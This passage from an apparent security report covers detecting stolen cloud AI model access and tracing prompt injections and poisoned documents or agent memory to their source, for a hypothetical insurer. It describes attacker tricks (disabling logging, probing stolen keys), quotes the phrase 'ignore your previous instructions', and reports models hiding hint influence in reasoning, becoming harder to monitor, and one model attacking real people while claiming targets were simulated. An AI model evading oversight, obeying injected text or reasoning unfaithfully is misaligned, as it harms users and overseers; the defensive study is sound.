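| September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Sysdig's calculation for Claude 3 Opus |
| November 2026 | Over $100,000 in one day | Charges in some of the cases Mandiant investigated |
| November 2026 | Almost $1 million | One victim of a reseller |

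In January 2025 Microsoft made public a lawsuit against a group of resellers who had collected its customers' Azure OpenAI keys, many of them exposed on public websites, and sold access along with instructions for getting around the safety filters. Buyers used the service to make fake intimate images of celebrities, among other things. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. In February Microsoft, which calls the group Storm-2139, named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Call logs could identify the stolen keys, but Microsoft needed evidence from outside its customers' logs to identify the people using them.

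The trade in stolen model access has continued. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations at several cloud and model providers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while the victim paid for them. In another case, thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. One attacker created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much damage each account had done.

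In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never activated the model service that the thief used. A company therefore needs detection rules in all its cloud accounts, including those where nobody uses AI.

### A change to the content log

Many intruders check whether Bedrock's content logging is on before they run a model. In early 2024, Sysdig saw attackers abandon stolen keys when it was on. Later that year, some attackers instead deleted the logging configuration and continued.

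Sysdig observed the same precaution in an intrusion on 28 November 2025. The attacker found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and moved through 19 identities in the victim's account. According to *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* (Nuth, 2026), the attacker gained full administrator rights in under ten minutes, confirmed that the content log was off, and then ran models including Claude, Llama and DeepSeek.

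A change to this setting is a strong sign of misuse because administrators seldom have reason to make one and a thief gains a lot from it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* points out that a single call can disable every rule that depends on the text of prompts. CloudTrail still records the change, because deleting the content log's configuration doesn't affect the management log. The company can easily check innocent explanations, such as a planned move to new storage, against its list of scheduled changes.

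An intruder can also leave logging on but redirect the logs to storage they control. A daily check that logging is on would still pass while the intruder received every policyholder's conversation. The insurer should also check where the logs are sent, and treat anything sent to an unknown destination as leaked.

Looking up the setting is a weaker signal than changing it. Nuth, who works for the security company Tenable, recommends alerting the security team to every lookup. But scanners such as Prowler have to read the setting too, so the insurer would need to exempt its own scanners first, or it would get an alert each time they ran.

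### What the management log can reveal

| Signal | Why a thief might cause it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An identity lists the available models, then calls one | To find out what the key can reach | A developer exploring the service |
| Calls from a new address or region | The thief works elsewhere or avoids monitored regions | A new server or office |
| A burst of calls | Many customers share the stolen key | A large overnight job |
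| A request for a higher quota | The current limit restricts resale | A growing service |
| Activation of a new model | The thief wants the most capable models | A planned upgrade |
| Repeated invalid calls | To test access without paying for an answer | A programming error |

None of these signals requires prompt text, so they work with the records CloudTrail keeps by default on Bedrock's standard endpoint. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* adds that a quota request appears under a different service name from the model calls. A search limited to Bedrock entries will miss it.

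Thieves often use software to test stolen keys. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines software that does this for AWS keys. Two platforms looked up the key's owner, listed the models, and then tried several Anthropic models with the InvokeModel operation. Other tools use Converse, a newer operation that works with many models. Sysdig saw attackers adopt Converse within 30 days of its release. A detection rule that covers only one of these operations misses thieves who use the other.

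The rule in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* produces an alert when the same key lists the models and then successfully calls one within 15 minutes. It applies only to long-term keys, which stay valid until someone revokes them, because most business applications use temporary keys.

That restriction reduces false alarms but leaves a gap, as a case from AWS's own incident responders demonstrates. On 22 September 2025 an intruder exploited a flaw in a web application to obtain the temporary credentials of its server. AWS gives the timeline from CloudTrail:

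1. At 15:53:49 UTC the intruder tried to create a user called "adm1n", and AWS refused.
2. At 15:59:29 the intruder signed in to AWS's web console with the same credentials.
3. At 17:20:00 the intruder listed Bedrock's models, in a different region.
4. At 17:25:48 the intruder called Amazon's Nova Pro model, which read 944 tokens and wrote 126.

The last two steps were less than six minutes apart, but Elastic's rule would not have produced an alert because the credentials were temporary. A simpler and better rule for this victim would have flagged any model call made with the web application's credentials, because the application had no business reason to use Bedrock. The insurer can write a similar rule by listing the few programs that should call models and treating every other caller as an intruder until someone explains the call.

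Filters can also hide model calls from an investigator. Each CloudTrail entry has a field that marks the operation as read-only or not, and AWS warns that model calls count as read-only, so they disappear if the investigator displays only changes. AWS's later guide for incident responders instead groups the Converse call with operations that are not read-only. Sysdig published a sample Converse entry that is marked read-only. The insurer can check how its own account marks these calls by making one and looking at the entry.

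### What only the content log can reveal

In the AWS case, investigators can tell from the token counts that the model responded, but not what the intruder asked. Without a content log, they can't tell whether the intruder entered personal data. AWS notes that this may determine whether the company has to notify anyone.

Prompt text can also help identify the intruder. One user of a stolen key asked Claude for help with a university project, and the prompt included enough names for Sysdig to place the person at a university in Russia. Sysdig believes the prompts passed through a program hosted outside Russia. If so, the IP address in the management log would have pointed to the wrong country.

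A prompt injection looks like ordinary use in the management log. A rule can search the content log for phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", but an attacker can reword them or write in another language. The insurer can detect the attack more reliably by looking for its effect. On 3 November, policyholder 5519 was signed in, and the assistant looked up policy 5520. A rule that compares those two numbers would have produced an alert within minutes, regardless of how the hidden text was worded.

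Detecting systematic copying of a model requires comparing prompts across many accounts. Suppose 300 accounts each ask the insurer's assistant 40 questions a day. None exceeds the volume limit, but together they collect 12,000 answers a day. A rule could strip names and numbers from each prompt, hash the remaining text, and count how many accounts produce the same hash. This finds copiers who fill in a template. Finding those who reword every question would require comparing meanings, which takes more computation and produces more false alarms.

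### Why an accurate rule can raise mostly false alarms

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary calls, so even a rule that is seldom wrong about an ordinary call can produce more false alerts than real ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

share = (m × d) / (m × d + h × f)

Here m is the number of malicious calls, d the proportion of them that the rule catches, h the number of harmless calls, and f the proportion of those that set off a false alarm.

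In this invented example, a large service handles 10 million calls a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. One rule reacts to a single event, such as a call from a new address. Another requires two events, such as a listing of models followed by a call.

| | One-event rule | Two-event rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious calls it catches | 99% | 80% |
| Harmless calls that set it off | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Real alerts a day | 990 | 800 |
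| False alerts a day | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Total alerts a day | About 11,000 | About 900 |
| Share that are real | 9% | 89% |

At ten minutes per alert, the first rule would occupy about 230 analysts working eight-hour days, and the second about 19. The second rule misses 200 malicious calls instead of 10, but thieves usually make many calls with one key, and a single alert is enough to get the key revoked. The misses are serious if they include every call that a particular thief made.

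The second rule's advantage depends on how often harmless use involves both events. If harmless calls from new addresses follow a listing of models only 1% of the time, requiring both cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001%. But a developer trying out Bedrock for the first time does both, and Elastic names such developers as a source of false alarms. Elastic doesn't publish a measured false-alarm rate for its rule, so the insurer would have to measure it by running the rule on a few weeks of its own logs.

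The share of alerts that are real also falls when attacks become rarer. With 100 malicious calls a day instead of 1,000, the two-event rule would produce 80 real alerts and 100 false ones.

Detection has to be fast as well as accurate. Elastic's two-event rule runs every ten minutes. A thief who spends $100,000 a day would spend about $700 between runs, so the loss stays small if software revokes the key as soon as the alert arrives. If no analyst reads the alert until Monday morning, the loss could reach six figures. Spending caps, which Sugue lists among the recommended precautions, limit the loss even when no rule detects the theft.

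### When failed calls looked successful

Detection rules also depend on the provider logging calls correctly. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) reports a fault in how CloudTrail recorded Bedrock calls. Until 8 July 2024, the entry for a call that Bedrock rejected as invalid contained an error code and a message. After that date these entries had neither, so a failed call looked like a successful one.

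Attackers send invalid calls on purpose to test stolen keys. For example, they can request an answer of minus one token, and the type of error shows whether the key has access to the model, without an answer being generated. In July 2024, a rule that looked for these errors would have stopped working without warning, and a rule that ignored failed calls to reduce noise would have started counting them as real use.

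Sysdig noticed the fault on 16 July and reported it the next day. AWS confirmed it on 22 July and announced the repair on 9 August, so the log was unreliable on this point for about a month, including during the burst of 61,000 calls on 11 July. An investigator with only the CloudTrail entries for such a burst could not have determined how many of the calls Bedrock rejected as invalid. Token counts now offer a second check, since a call that produced 126 tokens of output evidently succeeded.

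Some invalid calls never reach the log because AWS's software on the caller's machine checks certain settings of a Converse call and doesn't send the call if they are wrong. AWS considers this correct behavior. Someone with a stolen key can't use these calls to test it unnoticed, because the error is the same whether or not the key has access.

### An intrusion across four accounts

Management logs can be enough to reconstruct a long attack. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* uses CloudTrail records to trace a 2026 intrusion that Elastic calls CyberStrikeAI. The intruder used eight identities in four AWS accounts over 16 days, and in one burst made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds. Elastic wrote two detection rules based on the case.

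With such records, an investigator can follow an intruder who changes identity but keeps the same address or tools. This requires first collecting the entries from all the accounts. An analyst who saw the entries from only one of the four accounts could have mistaken one stage of the attack for the whole attack.

Elastic describes the intrusion as run by AI. The calls came too fast for a person to have typed them, but an ordinary script could send calls just as fast, so timing alone can't establish that a language model chose them. Nuth mentions better evidence from the November 2025 intrusion, in which scripts referred to code repositories that don't exist, a mistake typical of language models. An investigator would find that evidence in the scripts, not in a management log.

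### Language models as log readers

If software is attacking at this speed, defenders want software to read the logs too, and Hugging Face used language models to analyse the July 2026 intrusion into its own systems. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) measured how well models investigate attacks from logs. Its benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios. The researchers staged 25 on their own machines and took 26 from a large public collection of logs recorded for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The logs record what programs did on Linux and Windows machines, such as opening files and making network connections.

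The models had four tasks:

- decide whether an alert is a real attack or a false alarm;
- find what the attacker set up to keep access to the machine;
- find the attacker's moves to other machines;
- find stolen data leaving the machine.

The researchers split long logs into pieces that fit in a model's input and compared the answers with the known facts. On the DARPA logs, the five models scored as follows:

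| Model | Attacks recognised, of 5 | False alarms in 145 harmless pieces | Ways of keeping access found, of 4 | Moves to other machines found, of 19 | Data thefts found, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 116 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 115 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Every model recognised all five attacks, but the Gemini models also called about 80% of the harmless pieces malicious. Unusual file names and heavy activity often misled the models. When a model did find a real attack, its explanation was usually accurate. Larger models were not consistently better. On the researchers' own logs, Llama 4 Maverick recognised all five attacks without a false alarm, while GPT-5 raised three false alarms. Those scores may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because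 the researchers had used errors from some of the same scenarios to refine their instructions to the models.

Suppose a model with GPT-5's scores checked the 11,000 daily alerts that the one-event rule produces for the invented service above. If it kept all 990 real alerts and 8% of the false ones, about 1,800 would remain, and 54% of them would be real. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, about 9,000 would remain, and only 11% would be real.

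The first assumption is weak because a model that recognises only 55% of attacks would get five out of five about 5% of the time. The five models are also more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. AuditBench doesn't include CloudTrail records or attacks designed to mislead a model. Another benchmark that Anand and colleagues mention, ExCyTIn-Bench, is closer to the insurer's situation because it has models query logs from Microsoft's cloud and security products. The insurer could run its own test by mixing a few staged thefts into a week of its CloudTrail entries and counting what the model finds and how often it is wrong.

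## Tracing a harmful output to the input that caused it

The insurer can learn from an alert that the assistant looked up policy 5520 while policyholder 5519 was signed in. The content log contains everything the model had read when it requested the lookup, but it doesn't show which passage caused the request. An investigator might find a hidden instruction in a repair bill and stop looking, even though the model had ignored that instruction and taken the wrong policy number from another document. Deleting only the bill would then leave the real cause in the insurer's document store.

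### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest test is to delete one passage from the recorded prompt, run the model again and measure how much less likely the harmful output becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives this removal score as a difference of log-probabilities:

removal score of passage i = log p(y | x, C) − log p(y | x, C without i)

Here y is the recorded output, in this case the request to look up policy 5520. C is the set of retrieved passages, x is the rest of the prompt, and p is the probability that the model produces y.

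In this test, the model calculates the probability of each token in the recorded request, given the tokens before it, rather than generating a new answer. Multiplying these probabilities gives a tiny number for a long output, so researchers add their logarithms instead. Suppose the model generates the lookup request with probability 0.9 when it has every passage, but only 0.003 without the repair bill. The bill's removal score is log 0.9 − log 0.003, or about 5.7 with natural logarithms. A passage that doesn't affect the request scores about zero.

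Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, which can itself slightly change the probability of the output. The investigator can check for this by replacing the passage with harmless text of the same length. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) recommends this type of control for agents.

### When two passages carry the same instruction

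Now suppose the prompt contains four passages. A and B are repair bills with the same hidden instruction, and either is enough to make the model request the lookup. C and D are harmless policy clauses. If the investigator deletes only one bill, the model still requests the lookup because of the other. Both bills therefore score zero, the same as the harmless clauses.

The Shapley value solves this problem. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician and economist, devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one by one, in random order. Each passage gets credit for the change that occurs when it is added, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

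φᵢ = Σ [ |R|! × (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

The sum covers every group R of the other passages, including the empty group. |R| is the number of passages in R, and n is the total number of passages. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in R come before passage i. v(R) measures the output when the prompt contains only the passages in R. In this example, it is 1 if the model requests the lookup and 0 if it doesn't.

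For passage A, the calculation is:

| Passages already in the prompt | Share of orders | Change when A joins them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1 |
| C | 1/12 | 1 |
| D | 1/12 | 1 |
| C and D | 1/12 | 1 |
| Any group that includes B | 1/2 | 0 |

A's Shapley value is 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12, or one half. B also gets one half, and C and D get zero.

An attacker can also split an instruction between two passages so that neither works alone. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the example of one text stating that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and another telling the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Testing each passage alone, with the others deleted, finds nothing in this case, although it works well when either passage suffices:

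| Score for each of A and B | Either one suffices | The attack needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 1 |
| Testing each passage alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley values identify the passages responsible in both attacks but don't show which attack occurred. The investigator can find out by deleting A alone and then A and B together. If the lookup disappears only when both are deleted, the insurer has two complete malicious instructions to remove and may also have two uploaders to find.

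### How the number of model runs grows

Removing passages one at a time takes one run for the full prompt and one for each passage. Computing an exact Shapley value takes a run for every possible group of passages, and each extra passage doubles that number. Researchers therefore usually estimate the value from a random sample of passage orderings.

| Method | Runs for 4 passages | Runs for 12 passages | Runs for 200 passages |
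|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 5 | 13 | 201 |
| Exact Shapley value | 16 | 4,096 | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Shapley value from 20 random orders | At most 16 | About 240 | About 4,000 |

TracLLM reduces the work by searching in groups. With 200 passages and a target of the five most influential, it starts with eight groups of 25 and scores each group as if it were a single passage. It keeps the five best groups, splits each in half, scores the halves, and repeats until each group contains one passage. With 20 random orders per round, this takes roughly 1,200 runs instead of 4,000, and many of those runs use shorter prompts.

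ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, fixes the number of runs in advance. It deletes random sets of passages, 64 times by default, and fits a formula that gives each passage a weight. The formula adds the weights of the passages present, so it can't fully describe an attack in which two passages have an effect only when both are present.

### Tests on long prompts

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on a small open Llama model with 100 prompts from each of several collections. In one collection, the prompts averaged about 11,000 words. The researchers inserted the same malicious instruction into each prompt at five random places, split the text into 100-word passages and had each method name the five most influential ones. In the same year, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, added a faster method to the comparison:

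| Method | Named passages that were malicious | Malicious passages found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Testing each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| ContextCite with 500 runs | 72% | 60% | 411 |
| Shapley value from 5 orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Shapley value from 20 orders | 95% | 78% | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |

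As in the four-passage example, removal did badly because each deletion left other copies of the instruction in place, in this case four. No method could find every malicious passage, because an instruction sometimes spanned two passages and each method could name only five passages.

Testing each passage alone was about as accurate as TracLLM and a hundred times faster, but it was only that accurate because each copy of the malicious instruction worked on its own. In a test with GPT-4o mini that split an instruction between two passages, testing passages alone found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. An investigator could start by testing each passage alone, which takes four seconds, and then use TracLLM if deleting the passages identified this way doesn't stop the attack.

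AttnTrace uses attention values, numbers inside the model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. For each passage, it measures the attention from the harmful output's tokens to the passage's tokens and averages only the five highest values, because most tokens in a passage carry little information. When several passages contain the same instruction, the attention is divided among them. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each with 40% of the passages, so that copies appear together less often.

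The investigator can't read attention values from Claude or GPT-5, but can give the recorded prompt and output to an open model. Using the small Llama model as a stand-in, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's outputs when three instructions had been inserted, compared with 93% of those behind Llama's own outputs. Deleting the five passages it identified reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. The deletion result is stronger evidence than the tracing result because it was measured on the model under attack.

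The researchers also tried a case that resembles the repair bill. They had GPT-4o mini review an 18,350-word scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review. AttnTrace, again using Llama, took 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the instruction first.

### Poisoned document stores

Once the investigator has found one malicious document, similar ones may remain in the store, ready for the next policyholder's question. RAGForensics, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, searches for them through an ordinary model interface. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

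1. Retrieve the five documents that best match the question.
2. Give a language model the question, the wrong answer and one document, and ask whether the document tries to induce that answer.
3. Repeat this for the other documents, and remove each one for which the model answers yes.
4. Retrieve again from the remaining documents, and stop once five of them have passed.

If the first five documents are all poisoned and the next five are clean, this takes ten calls. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three document stores, and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. Between 97.4% and 99.6% of its verdicts were correct. It flagged at most 2.7% of the clean documents and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Its accuracy stayed above 96% when attackers tried to disguise their documents.

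The judge assesses which answer a document encourages, not whether the document caused the answer. It may therefore flag a document that contains the same mistake innocently, or miss half of an instruction split between two documents. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks designed to produce random wrong answers, because the judge has no particular answer to look for.

After removing the suspect documents, the investigator should ask the original question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack on the document store didn't cause it. The fault may lie in the model's training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares methods for tracing malicious code suggestions to fine-tuning files.

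These methods identify whole documents or passages. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an output to individual characters, so the insurer could remove the hidden line and keep the rest of the repair bill as a genuine record.

### Agents and their memory

An agent's harmful act may come many steps after it read the malicious text. *Tokengeist* (2026) points out that ContextCite, TracLLM and AttnTrace treat the prompt as a flat input and explain a single output. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to download software from a website and upload it to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the page made the agent register the attacker's login key and later clear its own working memory. An investigator who explained only why the agent cleared its memory might leave the attacker's key in place.

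AgentTracer reconstructs such a chain from the log without running the agent again. A language model identifies which actions the user's request allowed, including necessary preparation such as opening a file. AgentTracer then uses the agent's recorded reasoning to connect each tool call to the information that led to it, and traces the unauthorised calls back from the harmful act to the outside text that started them.

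To test AgentTracer, Yao and colleagues mixed records of successful attacks with five months of ordinary agent logs, which contained 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. Across 600 attacks, AgentTracer found the log line where the malicious text entered in 94% of cases. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the line in 94, the best competing method in 76, and the coding agent Codex, reading the logs directly, in 70. AgentTracer depends heavily on the reasoning text. When the researchers connected tool calls only by their order in time, its accuracy fell from 91% to 74%.

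An investigator may also have different questions about one act, such as why the assistant requested a lookup at all and where it got the number 5520. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) uses small open models to rank the earlier steps separately for each question. Each model processes the log twice and makes one backward calculation to estimate how sensitive the act is to each word, whereas removal took an average of 41 runs on the same logs. The full system combines three small models and calls a larger one when they disagree. On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions, it found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model that read the whole log. Because it was wrong on about a third of the questions, the insurer should treat its answer as a lead to check.

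Before a tool call runs, *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the user's instruction or something the agent read is causing it, so that the application can block the call.

Some agents store notes from earlier conversations, and an attacker can plant a false note by talking to the agent. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes one stored note at a time, repeats the harmful request and measures how much the output improves. It also looks for notes that contradict similar ones. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, where a fifth of the notes were poisoned, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Removing the notes that both checks ranked highest reduced the success rate to zero, while using the reruns alone left it at 32%.

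But when a quarter of the notes were poisoned, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after the clean-up. Tan and colleagues explain that the poisoned notes supported one another, so removing one had little effect, as with passages A and B. The notes also no longer stood out as contradictions. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring the whole memory from an earlier copy in such cases.

The agent may also have copied the false information into new notes, so an investigator who deletes only the attacker's original note could leave the later ones in use. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tracks the original entries separately from those the agent writes or changes later.

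### What access each method needs

| Method | Access it requires | Can it work without the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, Shapley values, ContextCite, TracLLM | Log-probabilities, or repeated answers through an ordinary interface | Only with an open model as a stand-in |
| AttnTrace | Attention values, and therefore the weights | Yes, with an open model as a stand-in |
| Liu and colleagues' system | Weights of three small open models | Yes |
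| RAGForensics | An ordinary interface and the document store | Yes |
| AgentTracer | A log that includes the agent's reasoning, and any capable model | Yes |
| MemAudit | An ordinary interface and a copy of the memory | No, because it repeats the harmful request |

A stand-in or a judge can quickly produce a short list of suspect passages. To confirm that a passage caused Claude's request, the insurer has to delete that passage and rerun the same version of Claude.

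If the host doesn't provide log-probabilities, TracLLM can compare the wording of each new answer with the recorded one. For a tool request, the investigator can count how often it recurs. With 12 documents, running the full prompt and each shortened version 50 times takes 650 calls. If the lookup occurs in 45 of 50 runs with every document and in 2 of 50 without the repair bill, the bill is almost certainly a cause. A fall from 45 to 40 could easily be due to chance, so detecting weaker influences takes many more runs.

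### What a rerun requires

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines the state to restore as everything the agent had when it made its decision, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. For the insurer's assistant, the records should include:

- the exact prompt, with the passages in their original order;
- the model version and the company that hosted it;
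- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the seed if the host accepts one;
- the result of every tool call;
- for an agent with memory, the notes it retrieved and a copy of the memory from before the incident.

A hash or a redacted copy of the prompt isn't enough to reproduce the output. If the log replaces the 5520 in a hidden instruction with "[NUMBER]", replaying the prompt may no longer trigger the lookup.

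The rerun must not send anyone's claims to a stranger again. The investigator can disconnect the real tools and return the recorded results instead, but this works only while the model makes the same requests as before. The investigator needs a simulated tool to answer any new request. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools.

To measure the malicious text's full effect, the investigator also has to restart from a point before the agent read it. Deleting the text later leaves in place any changes it has already made to the agent's memory or files.

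Even an apparently perfect copy can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each copy with a fixed program instead of a language model. The copies had identical hashes, and copies of the same state behaved the same way. But they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the copies omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When they saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

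The final task result was the same in every condition, so an investigator who compared only final results would have missed the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first rerunning the unedited history and reporting how closely the rerun matches the original. The insurer should do this before deleting any passages.

### Random answers and retired models

Hosted models can answer the same input differently even at temperature zero, the setting that turns off random word choice, and some current models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah notes that one cause of the variation is rounding in the models' calculations, which depends partly on how many requests the machine handles together. Shah found that a local model repeated its answers exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

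Investigators of hosted models therefore have to compare how often an outcome occurs with and without the suspected input. A few reruns that don't produce the harmful output don't rule out the repair bill as the cause. Log-probabilities are especially useful because investigators can use them to measure the chance of a rare output without waiting for it to happen again.

Shah applies the same idea to the steps of an agent's run. The software keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the agent redo one step many times, and records how often the harm still occurs. Redoing an early step also changes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear responsible. Shah therefore looks for the last step where a new decision still makes a clear difference. When harm requires two bad decisions, the software divides the responsibility using Shapley values. In an artificial three-step example, it assigned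 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to the third, close to the correct answer. Shah hasn't validated the method on real incidents.

Retiring a model can end this kind of investigation. A newer version may ignore the hidden instruction, so a harmless answer from it doesn't show that the bill was harmless in November. The insurer can't keep a copy of Claude, so it should check the retirement date as soon as it opens an investigation and finish the deletion tests before that date. Afterwards, the provider could run the tests if it still has the weights and agrees to do so. Otherwise, the insurer can still analyse its log with AgentTracer or a stand-in model, but it can't confirm the result on the model that leaked the claims.

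## Judging whether an explanation can serve as evidence

Suppose the insurer's deletion tests point to the repair bill, and the garage that sent the bill denies any part in the leak. The insurer may then have to defend its explanation before a court or a regulator. An explanation that was good enough to guide a search for other bad documents may not survive that. The insurer should ask three things about it:

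- Is it faithful, meaning that it matches what actually caused the output?
- Could somebody with an interest in the outcome have manipulated it?
- Does giving it to others create a new risk, such as exposing private data?

If the answer to the first question is no, or the answer to the second is yes, the explanation is weak evidence. An explanation that creates a new risk may still be true, but the insurer should limit who sees it.

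### Planting a hint to test faithfulness

Many models write reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and researchers check this by planting a hint whose effect they can measure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
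3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switches where the text acknowledges the hint / all switches

In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning text mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Later work uses this experiment as its baseline. Young reports that Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

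Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Across 10,276 changed answers, the average rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claims | How often the reasoning text acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
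| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The first hint resembles a false note in an agent's memory, so reasoning text may be least reliable in an attack that plants such a note. This is only an inference, since Young used exam questions and did not test agents.

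The higher average doesn't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen's figure for a model of the same name, but Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The method of judging can change the result substantially. For the professor hint, two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3% on the same answers.

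Some researchers dispute the test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for the hint's words can mislead because a model may repeat them without using them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the result also depends on where and how the hint reaches the model. The insurer should therefore plant its own test hints inside retrieved documents, where a real attacker would put them.

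These rates determine how much an investigator can conclude from silence. Suppose the investigator gives the repair bill an even chance of having caused the lookup, and then finds that the reasoning text doesn't mention it. If the model acknowledges 25% of real influences, the chance that the bill was the cause becomes:

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

With a model that acknowledges 89.9% of the documents that affect its output, the chance that an unmentioned bill had an effect falls to 9%. Both figures assume that the explanation never cites a document that had no effect. With the first model, the bill's absence from the explanation is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

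### Reasoning text in 2026

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which reasoning text can be unfaithful. First, the model may settle on an answer and justify it afterwards, which hint tests can reveal. Second, it may need the extra computation that writing provides, though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers look for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Third, the model may encode information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the text lowers its performance. No single test detects all three, and none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results for the full set of tests.

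Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured part of this change by testing the model on mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. If a model like this leaks a claim history, its reasoning text may not include the step that led to the leak.

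AI systems will probably keep getting harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. However, it bases this prediction on two imperfect proxies: how much a model can do without reasoning text, and how well it can control what the text contains.

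A model's stated reasons have already complicated one real investigation. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An investigator who accepted the reasoning text would have attributed the attack to an honest mistake.

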